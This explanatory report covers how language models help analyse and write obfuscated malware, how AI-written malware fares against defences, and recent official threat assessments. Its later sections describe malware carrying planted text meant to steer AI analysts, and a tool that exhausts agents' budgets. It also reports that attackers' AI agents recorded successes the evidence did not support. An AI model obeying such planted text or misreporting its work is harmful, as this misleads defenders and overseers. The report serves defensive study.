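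The matches were real, and SentinelLABS had noticed similar ones early in its own investigation. Sol then checked whether the rules, taken together, would meaningfully change each program. They did in LS-DYNA, the engineering software that fast16 targets, but in the other two programs they matched only scattered fragments, many of them common compiler-generated code. Sol withdrew its theory but kept the measurements. It also corrected the files that later stages would rely on and marked the old theory as rejected to prevent its reuse.

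Sol repeatedly traced which results depended on a faulty claim and changed its checks to prevent similar errors. For instance, after getting a detail wrong, it might start recording file fingerprints even for routine steps. A model that only softens a sentence after finding an error may leave in place other conclusions that depend on the error, which can do more damage in a long investigation than the original mistake.

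This is still a small test by a company with products to sell, and its staff decided when to release new evidence, pointed out important blind spots and judged whether the work was good enough. Red Sky Alliance reports that SentinelLABS does not think the models can replace senior reverse engineers, but says one expert supervising them can get much more done. The experiments used more than 23 billion tokens in total, although nearly 94 per cent of the text the models read came from a cache, which providers usually charge for at a lower rate.

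### Making claims easier to check

SentinelLABS had already encountered unsupported claims when using models to study Mac malware. Red Sky Alliance's *Automated LLM Malware Analysis* describes how single runs produced unreliable reports. Some errors came from faulty decompiler output or code that never runs, and the models also made up capabilities. SentinelLABS therefore set up a chain of agents, each using a different reverse-engineering tool and required to confirm or reject the previous agent's claims. This makes an error from one decompiler less likely to go unnoticed, though agents based on the same model may still share its mistakes.

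Their later system, VerifiedIDA, also addresses this problem. SentinelLABS's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence* describes its purpose as making AI-driven reverse engineering "inspectable, continuable and reusable". If other analysts can inspect the work behind each claim, they can find and remove unsupported claims more easily. If they can also reuse that work, they don't have to start again from the binary. However, the inspection still takes expert time.

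### A controlled study of people and models

The companies' cases lack a comparison group, which makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from that of the experts using it. Basque, Doria and colleagues, in *Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, provide one. They asked 24 novices and 24 experts to analyse two programs of more than 400 lines each: a server and an encrypted file manager. Each participant could use a language model for one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers then marked the participants' written explanations out of 8 and divided the score by the time taken:

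understanding rate = score / minutes

With a model, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a gain of about 98 per cent when calculated from the unrounded rates. The remaining difference between novices and experts was not statistically significant. The experts' own gain was small and also not significant, but with only 24 experts, the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

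Elsewhere in the paper, Basque and colleagues give novices' unaided rate as 0.06, but this is probably an average over all sessions, with and without a model, because the scores printed beside it match those averages. If 0.06 were the unaided rate, novices' gain would be only about one sixth, which seems to contradict the result for them.

The measure rewards speed. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes scores 0.10 points per minute, while someone who earns 6 points in 75 minutes scores 0.08. Scoring this way is reasonable if a security team urgently needs one server address, but less useful if it needs a full account of a break-in.

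The models were most useful for recognising standard algorithms, such as common ways of encoding or encrypting data. They gave suitable names to 85 per cent of the functions that used these algorithms, compared with 66 per cent for people. For all other functions, the figures were 57 per cent for the models and 65 per cent for people, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts may have gained less because they already recognised many of the standard algorithms. Better understanding was associated with the names and comments that people added to the code themselves, but not with the many that the models added.

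The researchers ran the study in 2024 and 2025 with models that are now old, including GPT-4o as the default. Participants had only static tools, and the programs deliberately contained no obfuscation. So the study doesn't contradict Check Point's report that AI saved a lot of time on XLoader, where much of the work was copying decryption routines and running them. It also doesn't show that experts would still gain little from newer models. In the later comparison by Doria and colleagues, the best models, working without human help, matched the ten best of these participants.

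### From one analysis to many detections

A single correct analysis can protect a very large number of people. Microsoft's Defender products scan more than a billion devices a month, and Microsoft can send a reliable detection to all of them. Check Point's work on XLoader could give other companies server addresses to block. A wrong analysis would spread just as far, so an expert should check each analysis first.

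The kind of information companies share also matters. Acronis had published file fingerprints for LOTUSLITE, but the variant Microsoft found had a different fingerprint, different file names and different installation folders. Microsoft's researchers still found it through Acronis's description of how the malware behaved. Such descriptions take more work to produce than a list of fingerprints, so writing them is a natural use for a model that can read code cheaply.

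The LOTUSLITE case also shows how slowly detection can spread. On 28 May 2026, one of the 72 antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged the file. By 4 June, a week after Microsoft picked up the file, seven out of 70 did, including Microsoft's own. Products from CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Sophos, Trellix, Palo Alto and ESET still missed it. VirusTotal may understate protection, because some products that miss a file in a scan can stop it when it runs. Ire needed only one run to recognise the malware, so faster analysis would have made little difference to customers of the products that did not flag it.

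Speed matters more for XLoader, because its developers keep changing it and old addresses soon stop being useful. It hardly matters for fast16, a 21-year-old toolkit that is mainly of historical interest to analysts. None of the companies reports how many infections or thefts its AI analysis prevented, so the benefit to victims remains unmeasured.

Companies must also decide how much of their method to reveal. SentinelLABS released its annotated fast16 code so other researchers could check and build on it, and there was little risk that the malware's developers would respond. Check Point published XLoader addresses but withheld part of its method for finding the keys, because XLoader's developers could have used it to improve the next version.

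## Does a model that undoes obfuscation make obfuscated malware cheaper to write?

Malware authors can learn from analysts' methods, as Check Point feared with XLoader. They could also have a language model obfuscate their code or check whether the obfuscation works. How much this helps them depends on how much effort or money obfuscation took before. It also matters whether the help comes from the model's skill at deobfuscation or just from its ability to write programs, because only the first would be a side effect of the skill defenders want.

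### The argument from shared skill

Obfuscating code and deobfuscating it require much of the same knowledge. An obfuscator has to change a program's code without changing what the program does, so whoever writes one must know which changes are safe. Whoever undoes the obfuscation must recognise those changes and reverse them. Suppose a program stores a loop counter i as 8i + 3. A model that can work out why the program keeps subtracting 3 and dividing by 8 has the information it needs to disguise another counter in the same way. Writing obfuscated code is also easier than reading it, because the reader has to discover a formula that the writer was free to choose. If this argument is right, a developer can't easily build a model that reads obfuscated code well but can't write it.

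Malware authors can also use a deobfuscation model to test their obfuscation. They already check their files against antivirus products, but those checks show only whether a product recognises the file. A model can show how much an analyst would understand. If it finds the server address, the author knows that the obfuscation has failed and can change it before releasing the malware. This kind of test used to require a skilled reverse engineer. Attackers could use Grover's fake-news detector in the same way.

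However, the test covers only the model that the malware's author tries. A security company may use a different model, run the program, or give it to a human expert. It can also keep a copy and try again when a better model appears, while the author can no longer improve a copy already in circulation. The risk of later analysis matters much more to an intelligence agency than to a gang with a short campaign.

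### Why disguise was seldom the bottleneck

Malware authors could obfuscate code cheaply long before they had language models. The obfuscators Tigress and OLLVM are free. *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*, a 2024 study by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports more than 180,000 downloads a week for obfuscator.io, a JavaScript obfuscator. Many of its users are presumably honest developers, but a criminal can run it on thousands of files without understanding how it works. A model therefore can't reduce the cost of obfuscation by much.

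The gang in the earlier invented example spent $20,000 on hiding 10,000 variants, and earned $5,000 an hour until protection reached its victims. If AI made hiding free, the gang would save $20,000, which is only as much as it would earn from four more hours undetected.

Disguise is also a small part of an attack. According to *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report from the British security company Sophos, attackers who use AI still have to get into a network, move through it, and take data out through channels that defenders can watch. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* that only 12 of 405 AI-linked malware samples even reached computers in real use.

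This is a good reply to the claim that AI makes ordinary obfuscation cheaper. But Unit 42 points out that well-known tools change code in fixed ways, so defenders can easily recognise their output. Custom obfuscation avoids this problem, but somebody has to design it, and design a replacement once defenders learn to recognise it. AI could do more for attackers by making custom obfuscation common than by making ordinary obfuscation cheaper.

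In the invented example, making the gang's $10,000 tool free would halve the gang's bill and leave the defenders' unchanged. If the tool instead produced less recognisable variants, defenders would have to read more of them, which could add far more than $10,000 to their costs. In Collberg and colleagues' terms, the attacker would gain from better stealth, even if the code were no more confusing to examine.

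### Reading skill or coding skill?

Even when a model helps somebody hide malware, its skill at deobfuscation may not contribute. New models have improved at most kinds of programming at once, and an obfuscator is an ordinary program. A model that writes software well could produce one from textbook descriptions, even if it were poor at reading obfuscated code.

Researchers could test whether learning to deobfuscate makes a model better at obfuscating by training two copies in the same way, except that one also practises deobfuscation. Both copies would then obfuscate the same harmless programs, and analysts would try to read the results without knowing which copy had produced them. If the skill carries over, analysts should take longer to read the programs obfuscated by the copy with the extra practice. No published study appears to have done this.

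The closest research uses obfuscated code for a different purpose, to teach models about programming in general. *DOBF* (2021) introduced training a model to restore the missing names of functions and variables. Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *ObscuraCoder*, using about 55 million pairs of plain and obfuscated code in seven programming languages. They found that models trained partly on these pairs were better than conventionally trained ones at understanding code, completing it and summarising changes to it.

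Practice with obfuscated code can therefore improve other programming skills, including some that involve writing code. This gives the shared-skill argument some support, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning to deobfuscate, because Paul and colleagues also trained their models to obfuscate plain code. Their obfuscation mostly replaced names, which is one of the simplest kinds, and their tests did not measure how well a model could obfuscate code. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

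In *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, a general reasoning model handled the heaviest obfuscation better than a specially trained one. The researchers think this was because reasoning models reconstructed what a function does rather than trying to restore its original wording. If so, any model that reasons well about programs will be able to read obfuscated code to some extent, whether or not its developer intended it to.

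A model's skill at deobfuscation matters most clearly when a malware author uses the model to test obfuscated code. If the model couldn't undo any obfuscation, every sample would pass, and the author couldn't use the test to tell weak obfuscation from strong.

### Disguises from the laboratory

Elastic Security Labs used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new protections for a harmless program, in the same one-week project as its Tigress benchmark. The same model could not defeat several of them by static analysis. The lab's researchers are sure that a skilled person, also using only static analysis, would see through one of these in under five minutes. They call another "a short-term advantage rather than a durable one", and expect tools that can run code to weaken it.

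This supports the idea that a model that reads obfuscated code well can help people design better obfuscation. But Elastic's researchers are professional reverse engineers, who could tell after each trial what had gone wrong and what to change. They designed the protections to defeat one particular model, and other models might have done better. They believe that any motivated attacker could now do the same in a long weekend, but a trial by experts can't establish that. They also didn't repeat the work with a weaker model, so it is unclear how much of the result depended on the model's skill at reading obfuscated code.

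Unit 42's older experiment, from 2024, tested rewritten malware against a detector rather than a model that reads code. Its researchers had a language model rewrite a few hundred real malicious scripts and discarded any version that no longer behaved like the original. Unit 42's own detector then classed 88 per cent of the scripts as harmless. Thirteen security products on VirusTotal had flagged one of the originals, a phishing script, but none of them flagged the rewritten version, even after four days.

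The 88 per cent is probably higher than a criminal could have achieved, because the researchers could see the exact suspicion score their detector gave each version, which outsiders usually can't. The VirusTotal result suggests that some rewritten scripts would also evade products the researchers had not tested against, but it is a single example.

The rewritten scripts looked more natural than the output of obfuscator.io, and their text was closer to the originals in randomness. In Unit 42's published example, the model's version was also easier to read. So the model made the code less conspicuous without making it more confusing, which takes skill at writing code and hardly any at deobfuscation.

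Unit 42 then used the same technique for defence. Its researchers rewrote malicious scripts from 2021 and earlier into 10,000 new versions and added these to the detector's training data. The retrained detector's success rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 onwards rose by 10 per cent, which could mean, for example, from 50 to 55 per cent or from 50 to 60. The researchers suggest that retraining made the detector less sensitive to superficial changes.

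These newer scripts came from real attacks, so retraining helped against more than the researchers' own rewrites. But Unit 42 did not report how many rewritten scripts got past the new detector, and an attacker could repeat the process. Palo Alto Networks also sells the service that uses this detector, so it has a reason to stress the improvement.

### Disguises from real attacks

In August 2025 Microsoft blocked a small phishing campaign aimed mainly at American organisations. The attackers sent emails from a small business's hijacked account, with an attachment made to look like a PDF. Microsoft's *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing campaign* (2025) explains that they disguised the file's code as business data in a way the company's analysts had not seen before.

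The Microsoft analysts suspected that a language model had written the obfuscation, and used Security Copilot, an AI assistant that Microsoft sells, to assess the code. It rated this highly likely because the code had long-winded names, generic comments and a needlessly elaborate structure. Nobody could confirm this with the attackers, so the evidence is one AI system's assessment that another wrote the code.

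The obfuscation did the attackers little good, whoever wrote it. Microsoft's filters relied partly on clues outside the code, such as emails that appeared to be addressed to their own sender and a link to a domain already associated with phishing. The obfuscation was also a warning sign, since an ordinary document doesn't need any. But Microsoft can describe only the campaigns it noticed, so its report might leave out attacks whose obfuscation worked better.

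A more ambitious idea is malware that repeatedly rewrites its own code to avoid detection. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that Google's researchers found that June. Its author meant it to prompt Gemini, Google's language model, to rewrite its code to evade antivirus software, in one version every hour. If this had worked, a signature for one copy might have failed to detect the next.

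PROMPTFLUX never reached that stage. Its author had disabled the function meant to replace its code, and the program could not compromise a victim's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's report classes it as experimental, but the summary presents it as part of a shift towards AI-enabled malware "in active operations".

The design is also vulnerable because the malware has to contact a model to change itself. Google disabled the resources associated with PROMPTFLUX. Defenders can also watch for unexpected connections to AI services. Sophos calls such traffic one of the few reliable ways to detect LameHug, another program that queries a language model while it runs.

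Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes another example, HONESTCUE, which uses Gemini to write part of its code as it runs. Google's researchers think one person or a small group with modest technical skills was developing it, and that it was still a proof of concept. They had not yet seen any state-backed group make a breakthrough with AI.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* lists four malware families with AI-assisted obfuscation: PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. It describes such work as "often experimental", but attackers linked to Russia have used CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM against Ukrainian organisations.

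CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM both contained AI-written filler that made them look like ordinary programs, but the attackers had not checked it carefully. Comments in CANFAIL identified blocks of code that the program never used, and LONGSTREAM checked 32 separate times whether the computer was on daylight saving time. Filler is an old technique, and AI probably made it quicker to write, but in these cases the filler also gave analysts something to recognise.

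A model can defeat signature detection without hiding anything. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a June 2026 break-in in which an attacker used a script to map an organisation's network. The script's title, "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", made no attempt to hide its purpose. Signatures were no use because the script was a one-off and defenders had no earlier copy to match it against, but they could still detect it by what it did. A model needs only general coding ability to write a new script like this.

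### Which attackers gain most

Skilled attackers appear to have gained the most so far. Some of the best evidence comes from *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), in which Cisco's Talos group studied the instructions attackers had typed into AI tools, using records collected from the attackers' own computers. Novices could create malicious programs that worked, but the programs did little, and the novices didn't know enough to improve them. Advanced users built what Talos calls "astonishing capabilities". The records come only from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, so some of the most skilled may be missing.

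VoidLink, a set of malicious tools for Linux computers, shows what an expert can do with AI. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), one developer with deep security knowledge used an AI agent to write more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. The company compares this with 30 weeks of work for three teams, an estimate nobody has tested. Its analysts at first thought a team had written VoidLink, and learned otherwise only because the developer accidentally exposed internal files. Clumsy traces like those in CANFAIL and the phishing campaign are therefore not a reliable way to recognise AI-written malware. Unlike VoidLink's developer, most of the forum users whom Check Point Research observed simply asked a model for malware, as if typing into a search engine.

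Disguise was only part of VoidLink, but it was the main purpose of a project that Sophos discovered in May 2026. A ransomware operator had set up about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against security products, including Sophos's own. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, and Sophos estimates that they did in days what would have taken a human developer weeks. The agents recorded success in almost every case, which the evidence did not fully support, but the operator did later deploy ransomware and steal data. The project used security products as the test, as Unit 42's experiment did, so it didn't depend on a model's ability to undo obfuscation.

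Basque and colleagues found the opposite pattern among people reading code, where novices gained more from a model than experts did. One possible reason is that their participants had a clear task with a definite end, while someone who writes evasive malware has to decide what to build, notice when the model's reports of success are false, and respond when defenders adapt. Doing this still depends heavily on the person's own knowledge. The tools have also changed, from chatbots that answered questions to agents that can carry out an expert's plan.

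Novices may still benefit indirectly, by buying from someone more skilled. A seller can spread the cost of designing a disguise over many customers. Split among 100 buyers, the $10,000 that the invented gang paid would come to $100 each. But as more people use the same tool, defenders get more samples to study and learn to recognise its output sooner. AI could help sellers counter this by letting them redesign their tools more often.

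There is little evidence yet that AI is making obfuscated malware cheaper to write on a large scale. Sophos found a seller who mentioned Claude Code when advertising PolyEngine, a packer that changes the appearance of malware, but an advertisement can't show that AI improved the product. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a growing market in AI tools that could help people with little skill or money. Sellers of almost every notable product advertised help with phishing, so disguising malware may not be what most customers want. Some of the sellers' claims are also false. Xanthorox was presented as an independent AI model, but according to Google, it relied on commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed.

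AI could also hurt sellers, since customers who can make their own tools have less reason to buy them. On the criminal forums that Sophos monitors, some members worry that AI will leave less paid work for people who write malware. Others dismiss AI and recommend relying on human skill.

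## How has AI-written malware fared against real defences?

Kovacs's figure of 12 samples out of 405 comes from Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Unit 42 gathered 405 files with some connection to AI from VirusTotal, published research and the sandbox service of its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. It then searched for these files in the records of the company's security products. Twelve had appeared on customers' computers, and the products had raised alerts about all 12 and blocked them. Unit 42 says this is because AI changes how somebody writes a program but not what it does when it runs, so existing detection methods still work.

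### What the samples were

Most of the 405 files were not meant to cause harm. The largest group was demonstrations that researchers wrote to prove that something was possible. Some demanded a ransom but gave a Bitcoin address from which nobody could collect the money. Others attacked only the computer they were running on, or had been uploaded to VirusTotal only once, by a university or research company. A second group came from organisations testing whether their own defences would detect AI-written malware. The third was ordinary malware that used the name of a popular AI product, such as a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency and has "ChatGPT" in its file name.

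The 12 files that reached customers belong to five families, and their links to AI vary a great deal.

| Family | Files | What it does | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec | 8 | Encrypts files for ransom | Researchers think a model wrote part of it |
| Recipe Lister | 1 | Opens a backdoor while posing as a recipe finder | Unit 42 classes it as a fake AI application |
| Oyster | 1 | Opens a backdoor after posing as a Dropbox installer | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write the delivery code |
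| Rhadamanthys | 1 | Steals information | AI played a part in an earlier stage of the attack |
| A fake antivirus component | 1 | Keeps malware running on the computer | Arrived with lures that used AI brands |

Unit 42 mentions seven FunkSec variants in its text but lists file fingerprints for eight, and the total comes to 12 only if there are eight.

FunkSec is the best example of AI-written malware in the study. Its developer compiled the seven variants between 1 and 6 January 2025. They share underlying code and do much the same things, such as switching off Windows' built-in antivirus, deleting backup copies and replacing the desktop background with a ransom note. Project names left in the files, including Dev, Darkzone and Darkfunk, suggest that one developer kept reworking the same program.

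Unit 42 thinks that seven versions in six days point to help from a language model. The pace alone is weak evidence, since a programmer fixing bugs may compile a program seven times in an afternoon. Large differences between the versions would be stronger evidence, but they seem to have behaved much the same. If AI did make new variants easier for FunkSec's developer to produce, this hardly hurt defenders, because the same rules could recognise all of them. In the earlier cost account, this is a case where analysing one variant is enough to deal with many.

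### What the count leaves out

Unit 42 published the study in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025. VoidLink and the ransomware operator with a dozen AI agents came to light after that period. The study gives no dates for the 405 samples. Any that first appeared after June 2025 would count towards the 405 but could not be among the 12, which would make AI-written malware look rarer in practice than it was.

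The percentage also depends on which samples are counted. Unit 42 does not give the size of each group, but if 300 of the files were demonstrations and tests, the 12 would be 11 per cent of the remaining 105, rather than 3 per cent of all 405. Including brand abuse adds conventional malware, which provides little evidence of how well AI-written code gets past defences. A count of distinct files also does not show how far each one spread. Recipe Lister is only one of the 405, but it reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts.

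Palo Alto Networks' customers are not typical victims either. They have paid for a product that monitors what programs do, while many households and small businesses rely on the security software that came with their computers. Malware that mainly targets those users could be common and still hardly appear in the study.

The most serious limitation is that Unit 42 searched for files it already knew about. The search fairly tested whether its products had missed any of those files, and found none that had reached a customer's computer without an alert. But changing even one byte of a file gives it a different fingerprint, so the search could not find new variants. An attacker who asks a model for a new script for each victim, or who gets self-rewriting malware such as PROMPTFLUX to work, would produce files that the search could not match. A vendor also can't count attacks that nobody has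 noticed. The finding that Palo Alto Networks' products caught everything therefore applies only to 12 known files, and the company would benefit if readers took it more broadly.

### How defenders catch code they cannot read

Even so, obfuscated malware often gets caught because obfuscation leaves a program's behaviour intact. Ransomware still has to encrypt files, and a password stealer still has to open the places where browsers keep passwords. Security products can detect these actions without analysing the code behind them. The rewriting in Unit 42's 2024 experiment evaded a detector that analysed only code, but it was designed to preserve the actions that a behavioural detector would look for.

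Recipe Lister shows how other clues can help before a program has done anything. It carried a valid digital signature from a company called Global Tech Allies Ltd. A digital signature names a program's publisher and shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, so at first the file looked trustworthy to tools that examined it without running it. But hardly any other software on the customers' computers came from that publisher, which was suspicious. The certificate behind the signature is no longer valid.

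The file's contents also looked unusually random. Analysts measure this with entropy, which depends on how evenly a file uses the 256 possible values of a byte. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual formula is

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₂₅₆ log₂ p₂₅₆) / 8

where each p is the share of the file's bytes that have a particular value, and values that never occur count as zero. A file that repeats a single byte scores 0. One that uses only four values, equally often, scores 2/8, or 0.25. Plain English text scores a little over a half. Compression and encryption both remove patterns, so their output comes close to 1. Recipe Lister scored 0.99997, which suggested that most of the file was packed or encrypted. Packing can therefore hide what a program says while making it obvious that something is hidden.

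Neither clue proves much alone. Harmless installers usually compress their contents too, and any small software company's signature appears on few customers' computers. Suppose a company receives 100,000 new files, of which 100 are malicious. A rare publisher appears on 90 per cent of the malicious files and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, while 80 per cent of the malicious files and 20 per cent of the harmless ones have high entropy. If the two clues are independent, both appear in 72 malicious files and 999 harmless ones. Blocking all 1,071 would seriously disrupt the staff's work, but running them in a sandbox takes far less computing than running all 100,000. Sandbox analysis finally settled whether Recipe Lister was malicious.

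### Where this protection is weak

Behavioural detection works best when malware does something that ordinary software doesn't. Mass encryption is easy to notice, but a backdoor that waits for instructions may look much like remote support software. Trend Micro studied the wider campaign that included Recipe Lister, and says that looking legitimate "at every level" was a highly effective way to avoid detection. The fake applications had sensible names and matched their advertisements. Users at more than 50 organisations encountered Recipe Lister, and nothing would have stopped it on a computer without good protection.

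Checks of entropy and publisher signatures can also miss malware. A script that a model has rewritten in ordinary-looking code contains no large encrypted block, so its entropy stays normal, as it did in Unit 42's experiment. Attackers can also steal a well-known publisher's certificate or use programs already on the victim's computer, and then checking the signature reveals nothing suspicious.

Sandboxes take time and can miss malware that detects them, and a behavioural alarm may come too late. Attackers can also practise against security products. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that the ransomware operator Sophos discovered tried more than 70 ways to evade them. Behavioural detection can still catch malware when obfuscation has hidden its code, but a patient attacker with AI agents can test against that too.

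### What happened after the study's data ended

Sophos's figures begin almost exactly when Unit 42's end. Between July 2025 and June 2026, staff who monitor customers' networks tagged 86 cases as possibly involving AI. Sophos reviewed each one and confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34, so even in this later period it confirmed fewer than half of the suspected cases. Its analysts found four more cases by other routes, including a remote-control program built with an AI coding agent.

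These figures cover only cases in which somebody suspected AI, and the signs are easy to miss. Zorz (2026) interviews Lindsay Kaye, head of threat intelligence at the security company HUMAN Security, about them in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*. Kaye says malicious scripts written with AI often have a tidy comment on every function, sometimes with emojis, which malware authors seldom bother with. Compilation removes the comments but leaves clues such as well-spelled log messages that all follow the same pattern. Obfuscation hides still more, and Kaye says it is no longer easy to tell whether a custom obfuscation technique came from a person or a model. She adds that, as far as she knows, she has not reverse-engineered any malware written entirely by AI in her current job.

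If she is right, any count of AI-written malware is likely to over-represent careless work, because malware with every trace of AI removed would count as conventional, whether it fails or succeeds. Researchers therefore can't reliably separate the two groups, which makes it hard to say whether AI-written malware does better or worse than other malware.

Kaye has seen a clearer change in volume. Advertising fraud campaigns that once used tens of fake apps now use hundreds, and new ones appear much faster. But the apps look mass-produced and share technical features, so a defender who recognises one may find many others. SC Media's *Armored Likho APT leverages AI-generated malware and BusySnake Stealer* (2026) describes something similar in espionage. According to the Russian security company Kaspersky, a group called Armored Likho uses AI to write the first program its victims receive. This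 lets the group change its methods quickly, and each campaign looks as if it might be somebody else's work. Its victims include government agencies and electricity companies in Russia, Kazakhstan and Brazil. Yet both of its main routes into a computer end with the same program, BusySnake Stealer. As long as that program stays much the same, defenders can look for it however the attack begins.

Existing methods seem to have coped with at least one more prominent case. ReversingLabs, which sells malware analysis, says it identified the malware described in Anthropic's report on the hacking group Midnight Blizzard weeks before the report came out. The company is making this claim about its own product, and it may still have identified the malware only after the attack.

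### The British assessment

The strongest evidence of a change in late 2026 comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public agency that advises British organisations on security and helps with serious incidents. Unlike the vendors, it has no detection product to sell. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), a post by three NCSC specialists, describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents carry out many steps of a break-in. Security teams originally developed these frameworks to test their own organisations.

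Martin (2026) summarises the assessment in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Compared with people working without such tools, the agents were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. They were also "noisy", generating a lot of conspicuous activity that made them easy to detect. The NCSC warned that later tools might be quieter.

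The NCSC's account broadly agrees with Unit 42's view that AI has not made existing defences obsolete. However, its evidence is mostly about break-ins, and an agent that searches a network for an unprotected way in may not use obfuscated malware. The account also shows why old methods that can prevent an attack still fail to prevent many in practice. One of the frameworks, ARTEX, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October.

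As with the missiles in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more attacks can cause more harm even if defences stop the same share of them and none is novel. Unit 42 measured whether products caught particular files, so its study could not detect this effect.

*Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026) reports that small and new extortion groups are trying out AI pentesting frameworks, but that affiliates of leading groups such as Akira and Qilin seem not to be. BushidoToken, who tracks ransomware daily, thinks the practicalities of running such attacks explain this. One newcomer, WhiteArmor, ran ARTEX from the same server that had hosted its public website, so researchers could easily connect the two. Leading groups may be better at hiding what they use, in which case some of them may be using these frameworks undetected.

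This is compatible with Cisco Talos's finding that skilled attackers get more out of AI than novices do, because the two observations are about different uses. An expert may gain a lot from an agent that writes custom tools, as VoidLink's developer did, but have little use for a noisy framework that anyone can download.

The NCSC's view of whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends on the time scale. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, has said that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, in its annual review, the agency expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own the networks, can change them and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The agency says this will take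 investment and clear direction. In the review, it also considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

By 1 December, the NCSC's tone was more urgent. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in the most capable models changes the risk for every organisation. The attacks the agency described in November relied largely on cheap open models and illicitly resold access, so they are a poor guide to what attackers could do with the strongest models.

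### Malware that tries to mislead AI analysts

Some malware authors have begun to target the models that analyse their code by adding text that has no effect when the program runs but may influence a language model that reads it. Unlike ordinary obfuscation, this is meant to change the model's conclusion and may not make the code any harder to understand. It suggests that malware authors expect defenders to be using AI.

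Cisco's Talos group uses a toolkit called CAIRN to find and classify malware that involves AI. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) made the toolkit public in September. The following month, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) described 84 samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In Talos's tests, the best attempts steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of runs. Fetterman thinks the text used in these attempts takes almost no effort to add but works inconsistently.

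A failure rate of 35 per cent would still be serious for a company that let one model decide alone. A second model or a sandbox would be a better check than running the same model again, because text that misleads a model once is likely to mislead it again. If the company analysed each sample three times and investigated further after any alarm, all three runs would go wrong about 4 per cent of the time (0.35³) if they were independent, but in practice they would not be.

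Fetterman also argues that defenders can always detect this text, because a model has to be able to read it. Attackers have made detection easier by copying each other. Talos found the wording from the earliest family, unchanged, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four authors. But "always" may be too strong, because a simple search may miss text that a model can read. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* presents ways to find such text in decompiled programs, but also examines how attackers could disguise it and how defenders might respond.

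The more lasting remedy is to build analysis systems that treat everything inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. This does not solve every version of the problem, since ESET has found malware designed to make a model refuse to analyse it at all. The strongest models may be generally harder to deter, since capable ones were not fooled by the notices in Spence and colleagues' experiment.

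### BLA and the Kremlin banking malware

Other methods aim to exhaust an AI analyst rather than persuade it. In late October 2026, the developer Timo Zhang released Blind LLM Agents (BLA), a free, open-source tool meant to stop AI agents from reverse-engineering and copying commercial software. Malware authors appear to have started using it within about three weeks.

SentinelLABS searched VirusTotal for traces of BLA and found 210 matching files from 31 October to 17 November. CBINEWS's *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026), an account of the research in a Chinese trade publication, reports that at least five antivirus products flagged 32 of them. Two of the files were disguised as part of SentinelOne's own security software, but they were about 3 megabytes, compared with about 47 for the real program, and had no digital signature.

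Both files closely resemble Kremlin, a toolkit for stealing from Brazilian bank customers, and SentinelLABS considers them probable variants of it. Elastic Security Labs' *Malicious browser extension* had previously described how Kremlin hijacks banking sessions through an extension that the victim never chose to install. The same user uploaded both files, and there was no sign that anyone had distributed them, so they may have been trials that never reached a victim.

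BLA did not stop the analysis. SentinelLABS gave its VerifiedIDA system one of the two files and a description of BLA's tricks, and the system worked out the malware's main behaviour without running it. The researchers then tested the system, with and without the description, on two sample programs that BLA's developer had published. It reached the same main conclusions either way, but without the description it hit the limit of 4 million tokens or 80 responses before finishing its report.

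That delay could still matter to a company that analyses files in bulk. At GPT-6 Astra's standard input price, 4 million tokens would cost $40 before any discounts. A company with a limit of $2 per sample would have stopped long before reaching that total. But once somebody has described BLA's tricks, every analyst can give the description to a model. The developer can respond by changing the tool, and so can anybody else, because BLA is open source.

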